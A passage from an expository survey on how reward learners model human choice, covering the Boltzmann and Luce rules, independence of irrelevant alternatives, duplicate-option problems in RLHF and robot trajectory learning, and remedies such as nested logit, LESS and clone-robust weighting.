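Whichever form the weight takes, a language model is overruling what people said. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting it decide which preferences are genuine risks being paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that developers shouldn't thoughtlessly pass these biases on to systems whose advice people may accept with little question.

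The reply is convincing for errors of logic. In one experiment, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who wants accurate answers would presumably want a system to correct the mistake.

Attributing a choice to bias is less convincing when there is no right answer. An annotator who prefers a comforting reply to a blunt one may be avoiding an unpleasant truth, or may think that kindness matters more in that conversation. Experiments can show that people are prone to a bias without showing that it explains this particular choice. Horter and colleagues aim to recover the preference a person would express without the bias. Developers could partly test whether they have recovered it by showing annotators the judge's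 objection and asking whether they want to change their answer. If many annotators understand the objection and still keep their choice, the judge may be overriding their values.

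## Duplicate and similar options

A learner can also go wrong because of the list of options it assumes people had. The Boltzmann model uses each option's reward and ignores how much the options resemble one another, and this follows directly from the formula. When a person chooses from a set, the probabilities of A and B have the same denominator, which cancels if we divide one by the other:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β r(A)) / exp(β r(B)) = exp(β (r(A) − r(B))).

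This ratio does not depend on the other options, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If someone is three times as likely to choose A as B when those are the only options, they must still be three times as likely to choose A as B when there are a hundred others.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this property an axiom in 1959. It implies that each option s has a positive value v(s), and that people choose it with probability

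P(s) = v(s) / Σ v(t), with the sum over all options t in the set.

This follows because we can give one option the value 1 and every other option a value equal to its odds against that one. If the odds are the same in every set, the probabilities in each set must be proportional to these values. The Boltzmann model is Luce's rule with v = exp(βr). *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) calls the axiom the defining property of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings.

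### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960, and the best-known version of his objection is about buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. As Blavatskyy (2023) describes the example, the probability of driving should stay at 1/2, and each bus should get 1/4. But the Boltzmann model lowers the probability of driving to 1/3 and gives each bus 1/3, because the odds between the car and the blue bus can't change and the two buses have the same reward.

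*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) calls this the duplicates problem and gives an example where it reverses a ranking. A traveller choosing between a train and any one of three buses picks the bus 60% of the time. When all three buses are available, the traveller picks each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. A learner trained only on the pairwise choices would rank every bus above the train, while one trained only on choices from the full set would rank the train first.

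No value of β solves the problem. Equally good options get equal shares at every β, so adding a second bus always lowers the car's share from 1/2 to 1/3. If the car is better than the bus by 1 and β is 1, the model predicts that people choose the car 73% of the time with one bus available and 58% with two. Raising β to 1.69 brings the car's share with two buses back to 73%, but it also raises its share with one bus to 84%.

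The mistake arises because the derivation of the Boltzmann model described earlier assumes that each option's error is independent. A second bus gets its own error, and therefore another chance to look better than the car. But a commuter who overestimates the comfort of the blue bus will overestimate the comfort of the red one by the same amount.

A learner that infers rewards from choices mistakes the number of copies for a difference in reward. Suppose half of all commuters drive and the other half spread themselves evenly over three identical buses. The model can match the car's share of 1/2 only if exp(β r(car)) equals 3 exp(β r(bus)), which means

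r(car) − r(bus) = ln 3 / β.

At β = 1, the learner infers that the car is better by 1.10, although commuters like the car and the bus equally. If the company withdrew two of the buses, the learner would predict that 75% of commuters would drive. A lower β makes this false advantage larger, and at β = 0.5 it is 2.20.

### Paths of a robot

A researcher can notice duplicate bus options and merge them. This is harder with a robot's paths because they form a continuum, so there is always another path between any two that pass to the right of a vase.

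Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, in *LESS is More*, point out that near-copies are also unevenly distributed. Few paths pass between two nearby obstacles or run close to the limits of a robot's joints, while an open space contains a huge number that differ by millimetres. In their simplest example, one path goes to the left of an obstacle and an equally good one goes to the right. Adding two similar paths on the right lowers the Boltzmann probability of going left from 1/2 to 1/4. Their proposed model, LESS, gives less weight to paths with many near-copies.

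Uneven density also affects how much a robot learns from a demonstration. Suppose a person wants the robot to pass an obstacle on a particular side, and every path on that side has 1 more unit of reward than every path on the other. The robot assumes β = 1 and initially considers the person equally likely to prefer either side. The table shows, for illustration, how confident the robot is after one demonstration that the person prefers the side they showed.

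| Paths in the choice set | After a left demonstration | After a right demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 left, 1 right | 73% | 73% |
| 1 left, 9 right | 86% | 56% |
| 5 left, 5 right | 73% | 73% |
| 9 left, 1 right | 56% | 86% |

In the second row, the model gives each path on the right a probability of 11% if the person prefers the right and 9% if they prefer the left, so the robot learns almost nothing from seeing the person take one. For the single path on the left, the probabilities are 4% and 23%. Bobu and colleagues describe this as learning too little from demonstrations in dense regions and too much from those in sparse ones. If demonstrations conflict, those from sparse regions tend to dominate. Recalibrating β can partly compensate for the total number of paths, but not for their uneven distribution.

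A robot can't add up the probabilities of infinitely many paths, so researchers usually work with a sample. The last three rows of the table could be three samples of ten paths from the same room. There is no neutral way to draw a sample either. For example, spacing paths evenly in a robot arm's joint angles makes them unevenly spaced in the positions of its hand.

To test the effect of sampling, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people physically guide a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The researchers then interpreted each demonstration several times, using different samples of paths. In one example, two samples of 100 paths led the Boltzmann learner to the same most likely reward function, but with noticeably different confidence. A larger sample reduces this chance variation, but it still contains more paths from the dense regions.

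### Near-copies in language model training

Near-copies are also common in text, because there are many ways to word the same answer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that these near-copies can make a reward model give a higher score to an answer that most people dislike.

In the paper's main example, 60% of people like one kind of answer, 40% like another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. If every question offers two answers of the more popular kind and one of the other, people choose each of the two 30% of the time and the third 40% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 therefore gives the less popular kind a higher reward, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If every question offered one answer of each kind, the learner would favour the more popular kind by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

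Xu and colleagues generalise this to questions whose options come from a language model. With three or more options and enough data, the learned reward favours the less popular kind of option if the share of people who like the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the options, counting only questions that offer both kinds. In their simulation, 60% of people liked the popular kind and the language model produced it 80% of the time. By their formula, its average share of the options is 50% in pairs, 60% with three options and 66% with four. The learned reward therefore favours the popular kind with pairs and the less popular kind with four options, while three options are exactly the break-even point. With three or more options, the more often a language model already produces the popular kind, the more likely it is to learn to stop producing it.

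With larger choice sets, the simulated language models almost always produced the unpopular kind. This result depends on Xu and colleagues' training setup, in which the penalty for moving away from the original model becomes negligible as the data set grows. With a fixed penalty weight τ of 1, a reward gap of 0.29 would reduce the popular kind's share of answers only from 80% to 75%. With τ = 0.1, that share would fall to 18%. Direct preference optimization fails under the same conditions.

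Another version of this experiment used real language models and the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose an answer by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, both when the options were one answer from each model and when they were one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A Boltzmann model fitted to the pairs would give the short answer only a 12.5% chance of winning in the sets of four.

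Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs and another on sets of four, using 800 questions for each, and tested both on new pairs. The first picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, while the second did worse than chance. Every set of four had the same imbalance, and no human annotators took part. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism works in a real reward model, but not that it often causes trouble in practice.

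Xu and colleagues mention, with some caution, converting each choice into several pairs as a possible remedy. Counting the chosen answer as beating each rejected one doesn't help, because the short answer beats three informative answers when it wins, while a winning informative answer beats only one short answer. In pairs that mix the two kinds, the short answer therefore averages 0.9 wins and 0.7 losses per question. If annotators ranked all four answers instead, those who wanted information would put all three informative answers above the short one. The informative answers would then win 70% of the mixed pairs, as they should.

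Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the standard method, which fits a reward model to pairs, but some other methods fail even with pairs. In inclusive learning, the language model's own probabilities serve as the reward, so if people prefer one kind of answer to another 60% of the time, each answer of the first kind should become 1.5 times as probable as each answer of the second. With ten possible answers of each kind, the popular kind makes up 60% of the output. With ten popular answers and a hundred unpopular ones, the popular kind makes up only 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them, but they did not test this.

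### Are pairwise comparisons safe?

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that near-copies can change the rewards that the standard method learns even from pairwise comparisons, when annotators have different tastes. If enough people compare every pair, the method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so adding a copy of an answer makes results against that answer count twice.

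For example, suppose 40% of annotators rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a funny one third. Another 30% prefer the detailed answer, then the funny one, then the short one. The remaining 30% prefer the funny answer, then the short one, then the detailed one. The short answer has the highest average win rate, at 55%, compared with 50% for the detailed one. Adding a second funny answer that everyone likes exactly as much as the first lowers the short answer's rate to 50% and raises the detailed one's to 57%. The detailed answer now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. This would not happen if all the annotators followed one Boltzmann model with the same rewards, because the extra comparisons would fit those rewards.

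Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the effect with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest learned reward changed from romance to art. A modified method that gave near-copies less weight produced roughly the same rewards with and without them. The researchers point out that their example doesn't show how common near-copies are in real data sets.

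*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports that RLHF violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas Xu and colleagues criticise RLHF for assuming it. Both are right, because the term has two meanings. In Luce's sense, it means that the odds of a person choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. In voting theory, it means that a group's ranking of two options doesn't depend on how its members rank a third. A method can assume the first property and still violate the second, as in the example with the funny answers.

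### Similar options are easier to compare

Similarity also matters when there are only two options, because people make fewer mistakes when comparing similar ones. Suppose two phone contracts are identical except that one costs five euros less per month. Almost everyone will pick the cheaper one. If the contracts also differ in data allowance, length and network, but one is still better overall by the equivalent of five euros per month, people have to weigh these differences and will make more mistakes. The reward gap is the same, but β is effectively higher for the similar pair.

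The psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo studied this effect in 1969. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, developed measures of how hard two options are to compare. In their theory, for a given difference in value, a comparison is easier if the options share more features. It is also easier if one option comes closer to being at least as good as the other in every respect. They report that their measures predict errors and inconsistency in experiments with pairs of options.

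Shubatt and Yang's claim concerns pairs with the same reward gap, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' assumption that people make more mistakes with similar trajectories. Very similar options usually have a small reward gap, which makes mistakes more likely.

He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, analyse a class of models in which the choice between two options depends on

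(r(A) − r(B)) / d(A, B),

where d measures how different the options are and behaves like a distance. With a logistic curve, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/d, so each pair has its own coefficient.

He and Natenzon show that these models make a single testable prediction, called moderate transitivity. Roughly, if people usually choose A over B and B over C, they should choose A over C at least as often as the less frequent of those two choices. The Boltzmann model with a constant β makes the stronger prediction that they choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent one. Suppose A, B and C are worth 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the distance is 0.5 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 2.5 between A and C. With a logistic curve, people choose A over B 88% of the time, B over C 56% and A over C 65%. No constant β can produce these three figures, because people would have to choose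 A over C at least 88% of the time.

Correlated errors can explain both effects of similarity. Suppose someone judges the values of two options, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent, the person picks an option that is better by 1 about 76% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, most of the error cancels out in the comparison and the figure rises to 99%. Correlation also explains why adding a near-copy of a bus barely raises the chance that a bus looks better than the car. A separate β for each feedback type captures neither effect, because both depend on which options are being compared.

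### In defence of the property

Independence of irrelevant alternatives also makes learning much simpler. Ten options can form 1,013 different choice sets with at least two members, and people could choose differently from each. Under the Boltzmann model, nine reward gaps and a value of β determine the probabilities in all of them. A developer can therefore use comparisons of two answers to predict which of ten answers people would choose. Without the property, the developer would need either far more data or further assumptions about which options are alike, and those assumptions could also be wrong.

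The property may roughly hold when the options are clearly distinct. If a commuter chooses between a car, a train and a bicycle, an error in judging the train's comfort has little to do with an error in judging the bicycle.

The property can also hold for each person but fail for the group. Suppose half of all commuters prefer the car by 1 unit of reward, the other half prefer the bus by the same amount, and everyone follows the Boltzmann model with β = 5. Adding an identical second bus reduces the share of drivers only from 50% to 49.5%, because the new bus mostly attracts people who were already taking the bus. A learner with a separate reward function for each group would predict this, while a learner with a single reward function would predict a fall to 33%. Much of the trouble in Xu and colleagues' examples likewise comes from fitting one reward function to people who want different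 things. But separate reward functions don't help with a single commuter who is torn between driving and taking the bus.

Developers can test the property by asking some people to choose between A and B, and others to choose among A, B and C. If the odds between A and B are about the same in both groups, the property held in that test. A near-copy of A or B is the most informative choice for C, because the property is most likely to fail when options are similar.

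## Choice models that take similarity into account

Several models of choice reduce or remove the duplicate problem, but each requires information about which options are alike. For example, a commuter might like cars and buses equally and have a choice between one car and three identical buses. The Boltzmann model gives the car a 25% chance of being chosen, but this rises to 50% if the three buses count as a single option.

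### Grouping the options

The standard remedy in economics is the nested logit, which sorts the options into groups called nests. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* traces it to McFadden's work in 1978. In the notation used here, let S be the sum of exp(β r/λ) over all the options in a group. The probability of an option i in group g is then

P(i) = [S_g^λ / Σ S_h^λ] × [exp(β r(i)/λ) / S_g],

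where the first factor is the probability of choosing the group and the second is the probability of choosing that option within it. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ between groups. For n identical options, S^λ equals n^λ exp(βr), so the group counts as n^λ options. Three buses count as three options at λ = 1, about 1.7 at λ = 0.5 and just one as λ approaches 0. The car's share is 1/(1 + 3^λ).

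Within a group, people choose with a coefficient of β/λ, which is higher than β. At β = 1 and λ = 0.25, they choose the better of two buses 98% of the time if it is better by 1, but they choose a car over a single bus only 73% of the time if the car is better by 1. The nested logit therefore also represents the fact that similar options are easier to compare. But it uses the same parameter, λ, for this and for how much people treat similar options as one. As λ approaches 0, the probability of choosing a bus that is even slightly worse than another also approaches 0, so the model can't describe a commuter who treats the buses as one option and then chooses carelessly between them.

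As Bierlaire points out in *Nested logit*, researchers have to estimate λ from data. A single choice set is not enough. In the earlier example, where half of all commuters drive and the rest use three buses, the car and the buses may be equally good with λ = 0, or the car may be better with λ = 1. To tell which is true, a researcher needs to see how the car's share changes with the number of buses.

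One λ may not suit every group. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* gives an example with 452 decisions by Japanese firms about which European region to build a factory in, with the regions grouped by country. A single λ for all countries was estimated at 0.85 and barely improved on the Boltzmann model. Separate values for each country fitted much better, and ranged from 0.18 for the Netherlands to 0.86 for the United Kingdom. Ten regions would count as 1.5 options with a λ of 0.18 and as 7.2 with a λ of 0.86.

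The researcher usually chooses the groups, but *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) shows that they can be inferred from people's choices. The odds between two options in the same group stay the same whatever else is available, while the odds between a car and a bus, which are in different groups, change when another bus is added as an option. Each option must still belong to exactly one group. A robot's paths rarely divide so clearly, because a path may resemble one alternative at the start and a different one at the end.

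### Errors in common

Models with correlated errors build on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's assumption that people judge each option with a normally distributed error. These models don't require anyone to draw boundaries between groups of similar options.

Suppose all the errors have the same variance, those of any two buses have a correlation of ρ, and the car's error is independent. The commuter drives if the car's error exceeds the error of each bus. These three differences all contain the car's error, which gives any two of them a correlation of (1 + ρ)/2. The probability that all three are positive is

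P(car) = 1/8 + 3 arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (4π).

The table compares this with the nested logit in an illustrative calculation.

| λ in the nested logit | Car's share | ρ in the normal model | Car's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 0.9 | 42% |
| 0 (limit) | 50% | 1 | 50% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the extra buses take a noticeable share from the car, because each one still has a small chance of looking better than it is.

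The model allows similarity to vary by degrees. However, ten options have 45 pairs of errors and a hundred have 4,950, so a researcher can't estimate every correlation separately and in practice needs a rule that derives them from the options' features. The choice probabilities also have no simple formula in general, so learning with a large choice set takes much more computation.

### Choosing an attribute first

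Gul and colleagues locate similarity in what people want. In their attribute rule, each option is a bundle of attributes. A person first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value w, and then picks one of the options that have it. In the simple version, where an option either has an attribute or lacks it,

P(i) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(y)] × 1/n(x).

The outer sum covers the attributes x that option i has, the inner sum covers all available attributes y, and n(x) is the number of available options with attribute x. If "car" and "bus" are equally valuable attributes, the car is chosen with probability 50% and each of the three buses with probability 16.7%.

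Unlike nests, attributes can overlap. Gul and colleagues give the example of a traveller who is equally interested in two destinations and doesn't care about the airline. One airline flies to both places, and two smaller airlines each fly to a different one. If only the large airline and one of the smaller ones are available, the traveller picks the large one 75% of the time, always for the destination that only it serves and half the time for the other. When all three airlines are available, the large one's share is 50%, whereas a Boltzmann model fitted to the two pairs would predict 60%.

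Gul and colleagues argue that attributes belong to the person, not the object. They call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes how often the person chooses anything else. The choices of a commuter who cares about colour would therefore show that a red bus and a blue bus are not duplicates. But inferring a unique list of attributes requires a wide variety of options, including several that have only one attribute each. They also prove that attribute rules can approximate any model in which people maximise a randomly varying utility. Because the rules are so flexible, many different lists of attributes could fit a small data set.

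The rule also has an odd consequence for pairs. Suppose the two phone contracts in the earlier example, which differ only in price, have common attributes with a total value of 9, and the low price has a value of 1. The person picks the low price 10% of the time and otherwise picks a common attribute, which doesn't help to decide between the contracts. The simple version of the rule therefore predicts that people choose the cheaper contract only 55% of the time. Tversky's older model, elimination by aspects, avoids this because a person who picks a common attribute keeps both contracts and picks again until the price decides.

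### From attributes to trajectories

Bobu and colleagues derived LESS from the attribute rule. The name stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". They treat the complete list of a trajectory's features, φ(ξ), as its only attribute. The features might be the path's length and its distance from a laptop. If the value of this attribute is exp(β r), the attribute rule becomes

P(ξ) = [exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(φ))] × 1/n(ξ),

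where the sum counts each distinct list of features once and n(ξ) is the number of trajectories with exactly the same features as ξ. Exact duplicates share the probability of a single option. If no two trajectories have the same features, this is the Boltzmann model again.

Because a robot's paths are mostly near-copies and not exact duplicates, Bobu and colleagues replace the count n(ξ) with a density, which adds up how similar ξ is to each trajectory in the choice set:

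P(ξ) ∝ exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

They measure the similarity between two trajectories with a kernel, a function that is largest when the trajectories' features are identical and decreases with the distance d between those features. Their kernel is proportional to exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar.

To see how much depends on the bandwidth, suppose one path passes an obstacle 1 metre to the left and three others pass it 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres to the right. All four are equally good, and position is the only feature.

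| Bandwidth σ | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 25% |
| 0.2 m | 38% |
| 0.5 m | 47% |
| 5 m | 26% |

The similarity model approaches the Boltzmann model when the bandwidth is very small, because no path then resembles any other. It also does so when the bandwidth is very large, because all four paths then resemble each other about equally and the densities cancel.

Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth σ that maximises the summed log density of a sample of trajectories. As printed, each density includes the trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the formula would always select a bandwidth of zero. Leaving out that term, as is common in density estimation, solves the problem. But the procedure still uses no data about people. It measures how the trajectories are spread out, which may differ from how similar they look to someone choosing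 between them.

When someone compares only two options, LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model, because similarity is symmetric and the two options therefore have equal densities. So LESS can't represent the fact that similar options are easier to compare, and it wouldn't change how a reward model learns from ordinary pairwise comparisons.

### One path on the left, three on the right

To test the idea on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each to choose a path across a grid, keeping it short and avoiding an obstacle in the middle. The control group saw two equally short paths, one on each side of the obstacle, and, as an attention check, a bad path through it. The other group saw the same paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original path there.

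After three exclusions, the control group had 40 people and the second group had 37. In the control group, 47.5% went left. Given that figure, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left. LESS predicts 47.5% if the density is one on the left and three on the right, as the researchers assumed. The actual share was 41%. The study therefore tested whether three similar paths count as one, and did not involve the kernel or a fitted bandwidth.

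A chi-square test rejected the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4). Failing to reject a prediction doesn't confirm it, so Bobu and colleagues also calculated how closely each prediction could be shown to match the data. Converted into the share of people who go left, their results at the 5% level show a match within about 16 percentage points for LESS and about 28 for the Boltzmann model.

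These tests treat the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Its 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 62%, so the Boltzmann prediction could be anywhere from 14% to 35%. A test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 against the Boltzmann model, which is suggestive but does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

The observed share lies between the two predictions. A nested logit with a λ of about 0.24 would match it, and so would LESS with a density of 2.3 instead of 3 on the right. However, the data are compatible with every λ from 0 to 1. Each group would need at least 450 people to distinguish 0.24 from 0 reliably.

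Different tastes could also explain the result without changing the Boltzmann model. Suppose half of the participants prefer the left by 2.5 units of reward, the other half prefer the right by the same amount, and everyone has β = 1. The model then predicts that 50% of the control group and 41% of the second group go left. Each participant made only one choice, so the study can't rule this out. Asking the same people to choose from both sets, several times each, would help test this explanation.

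Both models predicted that people would choose the three paths on the right equally often, but people favoured one of them. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these people may have cared about something the models left out, such as the distance from the obstacle.

### Learning from demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues then tested whether a robot learns better rewards with LESS. In a simulated grid with two objects, the robot had to learn from demonstrations whether to stay close to each object or keep away. For each of eight true reward functions, they randomly drew 150 sets of demonstrations from simulated people who followed LESS and 150 from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model, for a total of 1,200 sets of each kind.

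The robot assigned more probability to the true reward when its model matched the simulated people, whichever model that was (p < 0.001 in both cases), as one would expect of a learner that knows how its data was generated. LESS therefore improves learning if people behave as it assumes, and the evidence on whether they do is the user study.

In a further test, the simulated people also judged similarity by a path's average position, a feature the robot didn't know about. LESS still learned better from these people than the Boltzmann model did. Bobu and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because, in the worst case, a feature missing from the robot's model could make all the options look different to the person, and then the Boltzmann model might be the better choice.

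In the robot arm experiment described earlier, the 12 participants guided the coffee mug close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. For each demonstration, the researchers drew ten sets of alternative paths and measured how much the learned beliefs differed between the sets. They repeated this with sets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 paths.

In the laptop task, beliefs varied significantly less with LESS for sets of up to 100 paths (p < 0.001), with no significant difference for larger sets. LESS also did better in the table task. In the task of keeping away from the body, the methods differed significantly only at 1,000 paths. LESS is steadier with small samples because dividing by the density corrects for regions where the sample happens to contain many paths.

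When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations of a task, the result reversed, and the Boltzmann learner was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to that learner overreacting to demonstrations in sparse regions. With 12 demonstrations, at least one probably lies in such a region and dominates the inferred reward whichever sample the robot uses. Nobody knew these people's true rewards, so the experiment measured only consistency, which doesn't imply accuracy because a robot that ignored every demonstration would also be perfectly consistent.

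Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, replace a different part of the model. Dragan is also one of the researchers behind LESS. In their example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model of trajectories with a known reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy π, with

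P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π).

Four walks along route A then make it likely that the person's policy is to take route A. In the cooking game Overcooked, this model predicted people's actions far better than the Boltzmann model, and about as well as a program trained on much more data to imitate people.

Unlike the normal model above, this model links errors across time rather than across options, so it doesn't solve the duplicate problem. If someone faces four equally good actions and the model treats them symmetrically, its first prediction gives each action a 25% probability, even if three of them are nearly the same.

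### What people know beforehand

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain mistakes by the cost of finding out which option is best. The person starts with prior beliefs about the options, decides what to investigate and how thoroughly, and then chooses. The cost is proportional to how much the investigation reduces uncertainty, which roughly corresponds to paying a fee for every yes-or-no question. If v(i) is the payoff of option i and c is the cost per unit of information, the best strategy leads to

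P(i) = p(i) exp(v(i)/c) / Σ p(j) exp(v(j)/c),

where p(i) is how often the person would choose option i on average, given only the prior beliefs. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/c and an extra weight for options that look promising in advance.

If all the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the ordinary Boltzmann model is exactly right. Matějka and McKay prove that two options count as one if the person knows in advance that they have the same payoff. So if the car and the three buses turn out to be equally good, a commuter who knew nothing that distinguished the four options will choose the car 25% of the time. That rises to 50% if the commuter knew that the buses were interchangeable but had no reason to favour either the bus or the car.

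This difference could matter for feedback. Someone guiding a robot arm can see that two neighbouring paths are nearly the same, but an annotator about to read four answers doesn't yet know that three of them are paraphrases. On this theory, a correction for similarity would suit the person guiding the arm better than the annotator, even if the options are equally similar in both cases.

Partial similarity also affects choices. In another example by Matějka and McKay, a train has a certain payoff of 0.5, and each of two buses has a payoff of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the buses always have the same payoff, people take a bus half the time. As the correlation between the buses' payoffs falls, it becomes more likely that at least one bus has a payoff of 1, so people take buses more often. If the buses always have opposite payoffs, nobody takes the train.

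The theory even allows a new option to make an existing one more popular. Suppose a commuter thinks the bus is probably slow and drives without checking. Then a train service opens that is excellent on days when the bus is slow and terrible when it is fast, so checking becomes worthwhile. On some days the commuter finds that the bus is fast and takes it. The nested logit, correlated errors and the attribute rule don't allow this, because in those models a new option can only take choices away from the others.

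A researcher would struggle to tell from choices alone whether costly information or noisy judgment produced them. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given prior beliefs, inattention with other kinds of information cost can reproduce any model that adds a random error to each option's value. A researcher could try to separate the explanations by changing what people know before they choose, for example by telling some of them which options are copies.

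### Choosing the measure of similarity

All of these corrections can do harm if the model treats options as duplicates when people see real differences between them. Suppose a robot has one path on the left and three on the right, and people's errors in judging the four paths are independent, so the Boltzmann model is correct. With β = 1, the robot considers it equally likely that either every path on the left is better by 1 or every path on the right is. After a demonstration on the right, it should be 63% confident that the person prefers the right. After one on the left, it should be 81% confident that the person prefers the left. If LESS treats the three paths on the right as duplicates, it gives 73% in both cases, which is too confident after a demonstration on the right and not confident enough after one on the left.

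The units of the features matter too, because the kernel in LESS uses a single bandwidth for all of them. If the features are distance from a laptop and smoothness of movement, changing the distance from metres to centimetres makes it count a hundred times as much when measuring similarity. Refitting the bandwidth can't restore the balance, because it rescales both features together. Someone has to decide how many centimetres count as much as one unit of smoothness. People may disagree about this, and the same person may judge similarity differently when carrying coffee than when carrying a book.

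For text, similarity is usually measured by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent meaning. The modified method of Procaccia and colleagues uses these distances to set how much less weight near-copies get. This corrects the balance of the data but keeps the Boltzmann formula for each comparison. In the earlier example of short, detailed and funny answers, halving the weight of each of the two funny answers would restore the short answer's win rate to 55% and put it back in first place.

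Their guarantee relies on the assumption that the rewards of two answers differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the answers. Replacing an adjective with a synonym fits this assumption well. But replacing "5 mg" with "50 mg" in medical advice may move the embedding just as little while making a safe answer dangerous. A method that treats these two answers as near-copies would give both less weight, even though the reward model needs to learn the difference between them.
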